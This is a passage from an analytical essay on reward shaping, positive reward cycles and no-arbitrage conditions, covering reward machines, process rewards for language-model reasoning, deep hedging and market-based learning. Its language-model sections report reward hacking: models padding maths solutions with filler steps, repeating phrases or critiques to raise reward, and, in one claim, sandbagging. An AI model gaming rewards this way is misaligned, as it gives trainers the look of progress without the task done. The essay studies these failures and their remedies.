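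They also trained agents on five control tasks with a hidden memory. One action repeated whichever other action the agent had taken last, which the agent couldn't observe. On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land, their method finished with an average return of 146, compared with 10 for DQN, a standard method. Three methods with built-in memory learned more slowly but finished higher, at 154 to 169. On BipedalWalker, a walking task, their method finished highest, at 146, but the standard deviation between runs was 114.

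The method isn't a test for safe shaping, because its formula puts the discount factor on the other state:

u(s′) − γu(s)

Suppose u is 0 at A and 2 at B, and γ is 0.99. Stepping from A to B earns 2, and stepping back earns −1.98. This reward has no residual in their sense, but going back and forth forever from A has a discounted return of 2, while staying at A has a return of 0. A task reward of 0.01 per step for staying at A, which adds up to a discounted return of 1, would not keep the agent there. To avoid this, a designer would have to use γu(s′) − u(s) instead.

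### When the designer can't see the whole graph

All of these tests need a list of the possible moves. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the more usual situation, in which the learning algorithm knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. The algorithm can use a simulator to reset the task, or to carry out one action and get the next state. The designer can build a graph from the moves that occur, but it may leave out possible moves that haven't occurred yet.

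If each action has one known result, a positive loop in this graph proves that a positive cycle exists, because the agent made every move on it. A potential that fits the recorded moves doesn't rule out such a cycle. Suppose the agent exits every time it reaches C, so C→A never appears in the data. Potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 11 for A, B, C and G then match R + F on every recorded move, and every test passes. Later in training, the agent may try C→A and find the loop. If the designer wrote F as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with suitable terminal potentials, the formula also covers unvisited moves, so no data is needed.

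In a task with continuous positions or camera images, the agent may never return to exactly the same state. A program that treats every observation as a new state will then find no loops. Grouping similar states can make the program report loops that don't exist. Suppose an agent can only move forwards along a corridor and earns 1 per step. If the program treats the whole corridor as one state, each step looks like a loop whose rewards sum to 1, although the agent can never go back.

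A neural network can replace the table of potentials in a least-squares fit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the fit approaches the best possible one as the data grows, but they assume that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best parameters. Even then, the fit covers only the kinds of transitions that the agent's policy produces.

Random transitions cause a different error. In the X–Y task with a cost of 6, Bellman-Ford reports the chance loop X→X as a positive cycle and Karp's method gives a mean of 3, although the actual gain is zero. A lasting profit is still impossible if these methods find no positive cycle, but if they find one, the designer needs the linear program for random transitions to check whether it yields a lasting profit. Random transitions also affect the least-squares residual because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they leave errors in individual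 samples even when the value estimates are exact.

### Reward machines have a known graph

Sometimes the designer does know part of the graph because they wrote it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes rewards that come from a small automaton, which has a few internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. For a robot that delivers coffee, the machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet". It moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. The agent's full state is the pair of its environment state and the machine's state.

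Suppose each change of machine state has a fixed reward. Bellman-Ford can then easily check a five-state machine for positive cycles, even if the environment is enormous. Any loop in the full task returns both the environment and the machine to their starting states, so it traces a closed path through the machine. If no cycle in the machine has a positive sum, no loop in the full task can have a positive total reward from the machine.

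The converse fails because the check leaves out the environment. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent opens a door, then resets without a penalty when the door is locked again. The machine has a positive cycle, but the agent can never complete it if nothing in the environment can lock the door. Resources can also run out. If a machine gives a reward for each piece of wood and then resets, the agent can repeat the cycle only until no trees are left, because the environment doesn't reset with the machine. A positive cycle in the machine is therefore a reason to examine the environment, but it doesn't prove that the agent can exploit the cycle.

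The designer may also want a positive cycle. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap. No test on the rewards alone can distinguish this loop from the bicycle's circle.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the reward machine to calculate potentials. They treat it as a small task in which the agent chooses the events, and set each state's potential to the negative of the best discounted return from that state. Because the discount factor γ is below 1, these returns are finite even if the machine has a positive cycle, so the calculation would not reveal one.

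The resulting shaping rewards show how a test of cycle sums can raise a false alarm. With γ = 0.9, the potentials in the coffee task are −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end. The robot earns 0.09 for each step it waits without coffee, so Bellman-Ford would report a positive cycle in F. But waiting forever has a discounted value of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same shaping reward the robot would earn by ending the task at once.

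### A language model as reviewer

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, and a second model reviews it, over several rounds. The reviewer's instructions include checking for "reward hacking" and "unintentional loops". In some tasks, a person also gave feedback. In one case, the reward machine didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up, so the person asked for a transition to cover this.

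Unlike Bellman-Ford, the reviewer doesn't return a loop or a potential that someone else could check. This matters because the paper's guarantee, Proposition 1, assumes that there are no positive cycles and that the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect beforehand. The guarantee is that, under these assumptions, the best policy for the machine's rewards is also best for the original task, which rewards only reaching the goal.

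With discounting, the proposition needs a further condition. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.99, so a two-step route is worth 9.90 and a three-step route is worth 9.80. If the machine adds a one-time bonus of 1 on the first step of the longer route, that route is worth 10.80 and the agent prefers it. The bonus has changed the best policy even though there is no loop and the final reward is much larger than the bonus. The guarantee is more reliable if all routes to the goal count as equally good.

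Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that all the machines in their experiments satisfy the condition on cycles. The machine they print for robot-arm tasks does not. Its states u₀ to u₄ run from the start to success, and these are its rewards for moving between the first three:

| Event | Change of state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The arm gets near the object | u₀→u₁ | 0.20 |
| The arm grasps it | u₁→u₂ | 0.40 |
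| The arm grasps it directly from the start | u₀→u₂ | 0.40 |
| The arm loses its grip | u₂→u₀ | −0.40 |

Approaching the object, grasping it and letting go returns the machine to u₀ with a total reward of 0.20. A robot arm could plausibly repeat this cycle by opening and closing its gripper next to the object. Completing the cycle once also breaks the assumption about the final reward. The machine gives a reward of 1.50 for success, but an agent that completes one cycle and then brings the object near the goal has already collected 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.60.

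The loop doesn't seem to have ruined training. In most of the robot-arm tasks, agents with the machine succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for success. Discounting may be one reason, because each lap delays the reward of about 2.30 that an agent holding the object can still earn by finishing the task. With γ = 0.99, if a lap takes ten or more actions, the delay reduces the agent's return by more than the lap adds.

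The error is that getting from u₀ to u₂ earns 0.60 in two stages but 0.40 directly, and the penalty for losing the grip matches only the direct reward. Changing the direct reward to 0.60 and the penalty to −0.60 would give the first four states exact potentials of 0, 0.20, 0.60 and 1.40, without changing any other reward between them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that formal verification could correct such machines automatically in future. Running Bellman-Ford on the five states would be enough to detect positive cycles.

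## Does the account help with step-by-step rewards for language models?

The account helps in part. Language models trained on step-by-step rewards have learned to repeat themselves to collect more reward, much as the bicycle rode in circles. But a model's text only grows, so strictly speaking it never returns to an earlier state. Without cycles, every possible reward satisfies the condition on cycles. The condition becomes useful once the designer decides which texts count as the same state.

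### A reward for each step

A language model usually writes its solution to a maths problem in steps. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step, or each action when the model works as an agent, so training can distinguish the good parts of a solution from the bad. A second model, called a process reward model, usually produces these scores by estimating whether the solution is correct so far.

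Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early demonstration of what can go wrong with step-by-step rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. A right answer earned 5, and each step earned a score between 0 and 1 from a trained scorer. To train the scorer, they took each step of a sample solution and had a model finish the solution eight times from that point. The step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

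Before this training, the model solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. Training on right answers alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When Gao and colleagues added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems, and more passes lowered it further.

One response shows why. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote five sensible steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then steps that consisted of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The ones that Gao and colleagues print scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but these rewards were still positive, so each step raised the total return. The response's total return was 146.42, while a right answer was worth 5.

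### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Write qₖ for the score of step k. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces each score with

Fₖ = min(qₖ − η, 0).

A step that scores above η gets zero reward, and a step that scores below η gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. Adding steps therefore never increases a solution's total reward. In the terms of the one-way price theorem, Φ can be 0 everywhere and the penalties are slack.

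The earlier limit on the damage from slack applies here too, so the model can lose no more task reward than the charges on the best solution. With η = 0.9, the five sensible steps above would incur no charge. But a correct solution with one unusual step that scored 0.3 would lose 0.6, as much as from a 12-point drop in the chance of a right answer.

A flat penalty on every step would again be a crude fix, because it would have to be at least 0.95 to stop the model from repeating a step that scores 0.95. Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty on solutions they had padded by hand, and the padded versions could still score higher than the originals.

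Delta works with differences. If the solution has K steps, the rewards are

- Fₖ = qₖ − qₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two,
- Fₖ = qₖ for the last step but one,
- Fₖ = 0 for the last step.

From any step k before the last, the rewards add up to

(qₖ − qₖ₊₁) + (qₖ₊₁ − qₖ₊₂) + … + qₖ₋ₗₐₛₜ = qₖ,

where the final term is the score of the last step but one. The scores after qₖ cancel, so the step rewards for a whole solution total q₁, however many steps it has.

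This is nearly potential-based shaping with Φ = −q and a potential of zero at the end, except for the timing. The reward qₖ − qₖ₊₁ is the change in Φ caused by writing step k + 1, but Delta assigns it to step k. The training algorithm evaluates step k by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which is qₖ plus the reward for a right answer. If Delta assigned each difference one step later, qₖ₋₁ would replace qₖ in that sum, and the choice of step k couldn't affect qₖ₋₁.

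Delta therefore limits the total but does not give policy invariance, because each step's return still includes its own score. With the weights in this experiment, a step that scores 0.4 higher is preferable even if it lowers the chance of a right answer by almost 8 percentage points. A small incentive to pad also remains, since an empty step that scores 0.15 adds 0.15 to its own return, though it no longer gets credit for the padding after it. Applying Clip before Delta turns this gain into a loss.

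Accuracy on MATH was 30.3 per cent with Clip, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both. The remedies stopped the collapse, but the best result was less than one point above the 30.6 per cent from rewarding right answers alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a larger model, accuracy was 83.4 per cent with both remedies and 83.2 from rewarding right answers alone.

### Why a text has no loops

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual way to model text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. The discount factor is commonly 1. With process rewards, the setup is the same except that each action is a whole step instead of a token.

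Each state is longer than the one before, so no state can recur. There is also only one route from the prompt to any given text, which is to write it from beginning to end. The possible texts therefore form a tree, with no cycles even if we allow moves against the arrows. On a tree, every reward has an exact potential. Let Φ(s) be the total step reward collected by the time the model has written s. Writing one more step changes Φ by that step's reward, so

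F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The raw scores that ruined the training run were therefore exactly undiscounted potential differences. Bellman-Ford would find no positive cycle in them, and fitting a potential to them by least squares would leave no residual.

The step rewards fail only the condition on endings. Without discounting, policy invariance requires Φ to be the same wherever an episode can end. Φ would have been 4.78 if the model had stopped after its five sensible steps, but the padded response ended with Φ above 140. Requiring Φ to be equal at every ending means that every complete response to a prompt must receive the same total step reward. Even without a theorem, it's clear that such rewards can't change which response is best.

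A designer could meet this requirement by making the last step cancel everything the earlier steps earned, as Generalized Reward Matching does. Padding would then gain nothing, but most of the guidance would also be useless to many training methods. After the model has written s, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), whatever it writes next. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models evaluate a step by the full return that follows it, and that methods without learned value estimates dominate. For such a method, −Φ(s) adds the same constant to the return of every possible next step, which can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

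This is the counterpart of Wiewiora's result that potential-based shaping only changes an agent's initial values, since a method that keeps no value estimates has none to initialise. In these methods, a process reward that does more than reduce noise cannot be exactly policy-invariant, so the designer needs some other reason to trust it.

### Grouping texts into states

To treat repetition as a loop, we have to group texts into states. Suppose two texts count as the same state when they have established the same facts about the problem. The step "ready" then leads from a state back to itself, and if it earns 0.15, it is a one-step positive reward cycle. A potential defined on the grouped states would give this step Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so the condition on cycles again rules out some rewards, including this one.

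For an agent that works with files or websites, one way to group transcripts is by the state in which they leave those files or websites. Opening and closing a file makes the transcript longer, so the full history never repeats, but the files end up as they were. A bonus for every file opened would therefore create a positive cycle in the state of the computer.

The grouping of states can also be wrong, as when a program treats a whole corridor as one state. Checking a correct calculation looks like a loop because it establishes no new fact, but a model that never checks will miss its errors. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, counted phrases such as "let's check" and "rethink" during training and found that, with their own method, these phrases became more frequent as accuracy rose. Penalizing every apparent loop might have discouraged such phrases.

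Zhang and colleagues also measured repetition without having to choose states. Their repeat score is the share of neighbouring word pairs that duplicate an earlier pair, or the same share for groups of three words, whichever is larger. If a model writes "the answer is 110" four times, only 4 of the 15 pairs are distinct, so the share is 1 − 4/15 = 0.73. For groups of three it is 0.71, so the repeat score is 0.73.

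They trained models with two existing kinds of process reward, one that scores each step separately and another, PQM, that learns to rank steps. In both cases, the repeat score came close to 1 while the reward rose and accuracy fell. One response began with a sensible treatment of an arithmetic sequence and ended by repeating "Let9". The repeat score measures only wording, so it can't show on its own that repetition increases reward. The simultaneous rise in reward suggests a positive cycle.

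### Rewards that an extra step can't increase

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, conditional reward modelling, makes every step reward zero or negative. A model estimates hₜ, the probability that step t is the first wrong one, given that all the earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is then

Sₜ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ).

Setting Φ = log Sₜ makes the reward for step t equal to log(1 − hₜ). A harmless repetition with h = 0.01 lowers the total reward by about 0.01, so the model can't increase its total by adding steps.

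Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee of policy invariance, but the guarantee can't explain why the method works. When they use it without checked answers, the task reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and shaping that preserved the optimal policies would leave nothing to learn. The method works because the potential differs between endings, so the reward is in effect an estimate of the outcome, divided among the steps. A complete solution earns log S for its last step, where S is the estimated chance that the solution is right. This is −0.11 if the chance is 90 per cent and −2.30 if it is 10 per cent.

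They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems and tested it on several benchmarks, including MATH500 (500 problems) and the 2024 AIME competition (30 problems across two exams).

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate step scores | 71.6% | 3 |
| Conditional reward modelling | 77.8% | 13 |
| Checked answers only | 76.2% | 9 |
| Conditional reward modelling and checked answers | 80.4% | 10 |

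Adding checked answers improved the result on MATH500 but lowered it from 13 to 10 on the AIME, which suggests how much chance affects a test of 30 problems. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between 3 and 13.

Making the rewards negative isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of ordinary step scores, the model's responses became very short and accuracy on MATH500 was only 71.4 per cent. This may be because every extra step adds to the loss. For example, ten sound steps that each score 0.9 lose 1.05 in total, while a one-step guess that scores 0.4 loses 0.92, so the guess gets the higher reward. Conditional reward modelling reduces this problem because its training pushes S towards 1 for every correct solution, however many steps it has.

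Another of their variants, which paid 1 − h for each step, doesn't fit this arithmetic. Accuracy on MATH500 again fell to 71.4 per cent. The reward is positive and should encourage longer solutions, but Zhang and colleagues report that these responses also became short. Since a blank line marks the start of a new step, a response could in principle have fewer words and more steps, but they didn't test this explanation.

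Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with PURE, which uses "min-form" credit assignment: it judges a step by the lowest score from that point on instead of the sum. An extra step can't raise a minimum, so repeating steps doesn't increase the reward. However, this encourages leaving out risky steps, because a solution with one step that scores 0.95 gets a higher reward than a ten-step solution whose weakest step scores 0.6. Zhang and colleagues note that PURE's developers found it prone to reward hacking without checked answers. PURE reached 76.0 per cent on MATH500 without checked answers and 82.4 per cent with them, the highest result in the comparison.

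To compare the rules, suppose every step of a solution scores 0.95 and the model inserts one more step before the end. The table shows how much this changes the total or, for PURE, the minimum.

| Rule | Repeated step, score 0.95 | Empty step, score 0.15 | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | +0.95 | +0.15 | A positive reward cycle |
| Clip with η = 0.5 | 0 | −0.35 | A charge |
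| Delta | 0 | 0 | A potential, paid one step early |
| Logarithm of the score | −0.05 | −1.90 | A charge |
| Minimum | 0 | −0.80 | Neither |

The minimum belongs to neither group because potentials and slack describe rewards that are added together. Clip penalizes an empty step but neither rewards nor penalizes repeating a good one, so the model no longer has a reason to repeat the good step but still has no reason to stop.

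### A charge that depends on length

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, combine a potential with a charge. They divide a solution into segments. At each boundary, they make the model answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The share of right answers is the potential Φ. The shaping reward for a segment that leads from s to s′ is

F = γₖΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γₖ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. We can rewrite this as

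F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − (1 − γₖ)Φ(s′).

The last term is slack. A long segment that leaves the success rate at 0.8 receives a penalty of up to 0.08, so the model loses reward if it writes a lot without making progress.

Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance because the original reward doesn't penalize long answers, and they want a policy that takes length into account. They instead prove the weaker guarantee that any correct solution has a higher total reward than any incorrect one if the weight on the shaping reward is below 0.5, and they use a weight of 0.3.

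The experiments compared the method with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer, on three models and five sets of maths problems. The figures are averages over the five sets.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SHAPE | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | −32% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | −30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | −23% |

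Discounting long segments too heavily can penalize real progress. If γₖ could fall to 0.7, a long segment that raised the success rate from 5/8 to 7/8 would earn 0.7 × 7/8 − 5/8 ≈ −0.01. When Ai and colleagues tried this setting, responses became about a quarter shorter than with a minimum of 0.9, and they report that performance collapsed.

Under GRPO, some responses to hard problems ran to the 32,000-token limit, often in repetitive loops. SHAPE largely eliminated these. Ai and colleagues credit the length penalty, which they call a "reasoning tax", with making the model abandon dead ends. But the penalty is proportional to Φ. If the model has no chance of success before or after a segment, the shaping reward is γₖ × 0 − 0 = 0, however long the segment is. The penalty therefore can't directly discourage long, hopeless attempts. The model may instead have learned to write shorter solutions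 on problems it can solve, and carried that habit over to the hard ones.

Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, MRT, for a weakness that resembles a reward cycle. MRT gives each segment the final result R plus a bonus proportional to R − Φ(s), where s is the text before the segment. They argue that this encourages "sandbagging", in which the model worsens its position to earn a larger bonus for recovering. In their runs, the share of segments that lowered Φ fluctuated under MRT, with some sharp rises late in training, but fell steadily under SHAPE.

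The formula doesn't clearly create this incentive. A segment can't change the potential it starts from, so subtracting Φ(s) changes the reward by the same amount however the segment is written. A segment that spoils the position makes a good final result less likely, and the bonus for recovery goes to a later segment. Sandbagging would be rewarded only if the earlier segment also got credit for that bonus. Φ did drop in the training runs, but something else might have caused it.

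### Repetition that can't accumulate reward

A model may also repeat itself when there is no running total to increase. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. Because there are only two options, the model can choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, wrote a flawed critique in 26 per cent of the cases where it chose correctly.

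Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for the critique. A separate model picks out the main points in the critique and in one written by a person, then measures how well they match. Wang and colleagues first used recall, the share of the person's points that also appear in the model's critique. The model being trained learned to write as many criticisms as possible, since an extra one could never lower its recall. They then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. The model receives a fixed bonus if its choice is right and its F1 score is above 0.5.

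In long training runs, the model learned another way to raise its process reward, which was to repeat the same critique. Its responses became extremely long and its choices got worse.

This resembles the padded maths solutions, but a response can earn the bonus only once, however often it repeats a point. Repetition must therefore have helped the model qualify for the bonus. Suppose a person makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. The model's precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 0.33, so it gets no bonus. If it repeats the matching point five more times and the scorer counts every copy, six of its nine points match. Its precision rises to 2/3 while its recall stays at 1/2, so its F1 score rises to 0.57, which is enough to earn the bonus.

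Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check first whether the critique repeated the same arguments. This changes what counts as a new point, so that several copies of an argument count as one, but it is neither a potential nor a charge. The scoring model has to group the repeated arguments itself, a task the theory of cycles leaves to the designer.

### Bonuses that pay once

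When a language model writes the reward for another agent, that agent may be able to return to the same state repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies agents in small grid worlds, where this is possible. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles. It completed the task in about 5 per cent of attempts.

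The generated functions could also keep a record of what had happened in the current attempt, so they could give a bonus only once. We can treat this record as part of the state. Picking up the key for the first time changes the record from "not given" to "given", and nothing in the same attempt changes it back. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it returns to the same state without receiving any reward. A one-time bonus therefore can't create a positive cycle.

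A one-time bonus limits how much extra reward an agent can collect from a mistake in the reward function. It can still change the best policy, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out and as the bonus on the longer route to the goal did in the reward-machine example, because it is neither a potential that is equal at every ending nor a penalty for looping.

The study also tried to detect bad rewards from a short training run. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts, the program warned the language model that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task, and asked for a new function. This test needs no list of states or moves, but it proves less than Bellman-Ford, because an agent making slow progress can also have a high reward and few successes. In a comparison with three runs per setting, removing the warning raised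 success on another task, KeyCorridor, from 71 to 100 per cent.

Further comparisons, with about ten runs each, suggest that much of the benefit came from telling the language model about common mistakes.

| Information given for each revision | Key-and-door task | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the short run only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
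| Results, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list warned against rewards that build up at every step. On KeyCorridor, adding the list to the results made a difference too large to attribute to chance. The further gain from the specific warnings was within the variation between runs on both tasks.

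## Has the absence of arbitrage been used to repair a learning problem?

The absence of arbitrage has been used to repair a learning problem in at least two cases, though neither involved reward shaping. In deep hedging, researchers changed the probabilities in a simulated market so that no trading strategy makes a profit on average. In internal markets, many small programs pay one another for control of a task, under a rule that these payments never create money. Both methods remove false profits, but they would not have fixed the three-state loop.

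### Profits that exist only in a simulator

A bank that sells an option may have to pay out later, so it hedges by trading other assets whose gains should offset that payment. In deep hedging, a neural network learns which trades to make by practising in a simulated market. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Murray and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with simulators that copy the past. The S&P 500 share index had risen over the previous ten years, so an agent trained on such data learns that holding shares makes money. It adds a bet on rising share prices to its hedge, and the bank loses money if the market later behaves differently.

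They call the bet a statistical arbitrage, meaning a strategy with a positive expected profit. It can still lose money, just as a policy with positive gain can still collect negative total reward in a given run.

The earlier stock, which costs 10 and pays 12 or 9 with even odds, shows how the bet mixes with the hedge. Suppose the bank has sold an option to buy this stock for 10. Holding two thirds of a share offsets the risk exactly. But an agent that maximises the average of 1 − e^(−x), where x is its profit, buys 0.90 shares, of which 0.67 are the hedge and 0.23 are a bet that the stock will rise. The agent would make the same bet if the bank had sold nothing. Buehler and colleagues show that the learned strategy always splits this way when trading is free and the utility function is exponential, as it is here.

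### Reweighting the simulated paths

Their remedy keeps the simulated price paths and changes how likely each one is:

1. Give an agent nothing to hedge. Train it to choose trades, and an amount of cash y, that maximise the average of u(y + profit − costs) − y. The utility function u rises more and more slowly, so the agent dislikes risk. Any trades it makes are attempts to profit from the simulator.
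2. Multiply the probability of each path by the slope of u at the agent's result on that path, u′(y + profit − costs). The slope is lower where the agent did well, so paths on which its bet succeeded become less likely.
3. Train a new agent to hedge on the reweighted paths.

To see why this works, suppose first that trading is free. At the best strategy, a small extra trade leaves the average utility unchanged, so the average of u′ times the trade's profit is zero. That average is the trade's expected profit under the new probabilities. The choice of y makes the multipliers average 1, so the new probabilities still add up to 1.

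In the stock example, the agent with nothing to hedge buys 0.23 shares. The multipliers are 2/3 for the path where the stock pays 12 and 4/3 for the path where it pays 9, and they change the probabilities from 1/2 each to the risk-neutral 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that hedges the option under these probabilities buys exactly two thirds of a share.

With trading costs, the probabilities need to change less. If buying or selling a share costs 0.20, the same steps give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The stock's expected payoff is then 10.20, so the cost of buying it cancels the expected profit. Buehler and colleagues call such probabilities a near-martingale measure, meaning that each asset's expected payoff lies between the prices at which the agent can sell and buy it. Of all the reweightings that achieve this, theirs is the closest to the original probabilities, by a measure of distance that depends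 on u.

### The experiments

Buehler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index, and generated 100,000 price paths of 30 days. The agent could trade the index and a grid of options on it, with costs set to 0.001. Before they reweighted the paths, many options had expected profits larger than the cost of trading them. Afterwards, the expected profits were within the trading costs, including on paths not used for training.

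They then trained a second agent to look for profits under the new probabilities, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. However, this agent paid twice the trading cost, 0.002, which made the test easier to pass because it could hide a small remaining profit.

The other experiment used a neural network as the simulator. Two agents, one using the original probabilities and the other using the new ones, hedged an option that pays a fixed amount if the index ends above a given level. The second agent's results had fewer extreme gains and losses. Subtracting the profit-seeking bet from the first agent's trades made the two sets of results match. When the researchers shifted the probabilities slightly against the bet, the first agent's results became much worse, while the second agent's hardly changed. This tests only the error that the method targets, so it doesn't show that the hedge withstands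 other errors in the simulator.

Deep hedging doesn't always produce such a bet. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) subtracts a standard hedge from the learned one and tests whether the difference is better than not trading under a chosen risk measure. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) runs a similar test on a 63-day option position with two risk measures and finds no evidence of statistical arbitrage.

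### Scaling up the repair

*DYSANOS* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, August 2026) applied the method to a new simulator of the S&P 500 and its options. The simulator generated 100,000 paths with 25 trading dates and 49 assets, which gave 1,225 average returns to check. Before reweighting, 984 of these were more than five standard errors from zero.

They reweighted the paths in two stages. The first stage made every average return zero, but this was not enough, because a stock that tends to rise after calm days and fall after turbulent ones can average a zero return and still offer a profit to an agent that watches the market. To look for such profits, they trained a trading strategy on half of the paths and tested it on the other half.

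| Probabilities | Largest average return, in standard errors | Profit of the trained strategy, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0 | 93.4 |
| After the first stage | 2.2 | 41.4 |
| After the second stage | 2.6 | −0.5 |

The second stage removed the profit that the strategy could make. But it took several hours on a powerful graphics card, and the researchers had to intervene by hand. They call the procedure brittle and unsuitable for production. The new probabilities also apply only to those 100,000 paths, so a new set of paths would need its own calculation.

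Two months later, Wiese, Buehler and Horvath (2026), in *GROMM*, built the condition into the simulator instead of reweighting. They first specify how random shocks move the option prices, then use a formula to set the average drift so that each option's expected next price equals its current price. They tested four versions on 570 average returns and found none more than five standard errors from zero. The trained strategies made no significant profit either. In a competing simulator from earlier research, 320 of the 570 average returns were more than five standard errors from zero. They report that the condition also held with all 5,001 assets in the model. However, the new simulator has less freedom than DYSANOS to match historical price movements.

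### Why reweighting can't fix a certain profit

The 2021 method requires a simulator without arbitrage in the strict sense. Suppose there is no interest and no dividend, and an option to buy a share next month costs less than an option to buy it this week at the same price. A trader can sell the more expensive option, buy the cheaper one and make money whatever happens to the share. The agent in step 1 would then have no best strategy, and no choice of probabilities could make the average of a guaranteed profit zero.

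The three-state loop with bonuses of 2 has the same problem. Each lap earns 1 for certain, so there are no probabilities to adjust. But the profit in the X–Y task depends on chance, so changing the transition probabilities can remove the gain, as reweighting does for the stock.

### Programs that pay for control

The internal market began with John Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s, in which simple rules bid to act. A winning rule paid its bid to the rules that had enabled it to act, so credit for a final reward could pass backwards along a chain. But Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system could create money from nothing. Schmidhuber proposed a system in 1987 that conserved money. Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added strict property rights.

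Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version in which each program has some wealth and can run its actions in simulation before bidding. It bids its estimate of the value of the resulting state, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, takes its actions, and collects any reward from the task. It also receives the next winner's bid. Its profit is therefore

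reward + next bid − own bid.

This has the same form as a task reward plus undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the winning bid in each state as the potential. The first winner's payment leaves the system and the last winner collects no later bid, so over a whole attempt the programs' combined wealth changes by the total reward minus the first bid. Similarly, shaping with a terminal potential of zero changes the return by −Φ(s₀).

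For example, suppose the winning bids in the original three-state task are 7 at A, 8 at B and 9 at C, which are the best returns from those states. The programs that follow the direct route break even. A program that turns back at C pays 9 for control, loses 1 on the move and sells control at A for 7, so it loses 3 each time and goes bankrupt if it keeps doing this.

A designer using shaping must supply the potential, whereas in the Hayek machine competition sets the bids. Baum's 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* reports that prices come to estimate future reward. Programs that bid too much lose money, and those that bid too little lose the auction. Wealthy programs create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money and take a share of their profits. All programs pay a small tax on computation.

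### What happened when money was not conserved

Baum and Durdanovic tested the system mainly on a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks, and earns a reward only for a finished copy. With a built-in function that counted the correct blocks, their best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200 blocks to copy. A neural network trained by a standard method, with the same function and an easier version of the task, could copy about eight blocks.

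The successful programs' bids rose roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks, which is also a natural potential for this puzzle. The market learned this bidding pattern from rewards at the end alone, although the designers had supplied the function that counted correct blocks. An earlier version of the system could solve large problems only when it was also rewarded for partial progress.

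They also broke the rules on purpose, and sometimes by accident. When new programs received money from outside the system, or a bug created money, the programs immediately learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the puzzle. When a high tax drained money too quickly, the population collapsed into nearly random programs. Choosing the auction winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, violated property rights and limited the system to six blocks.

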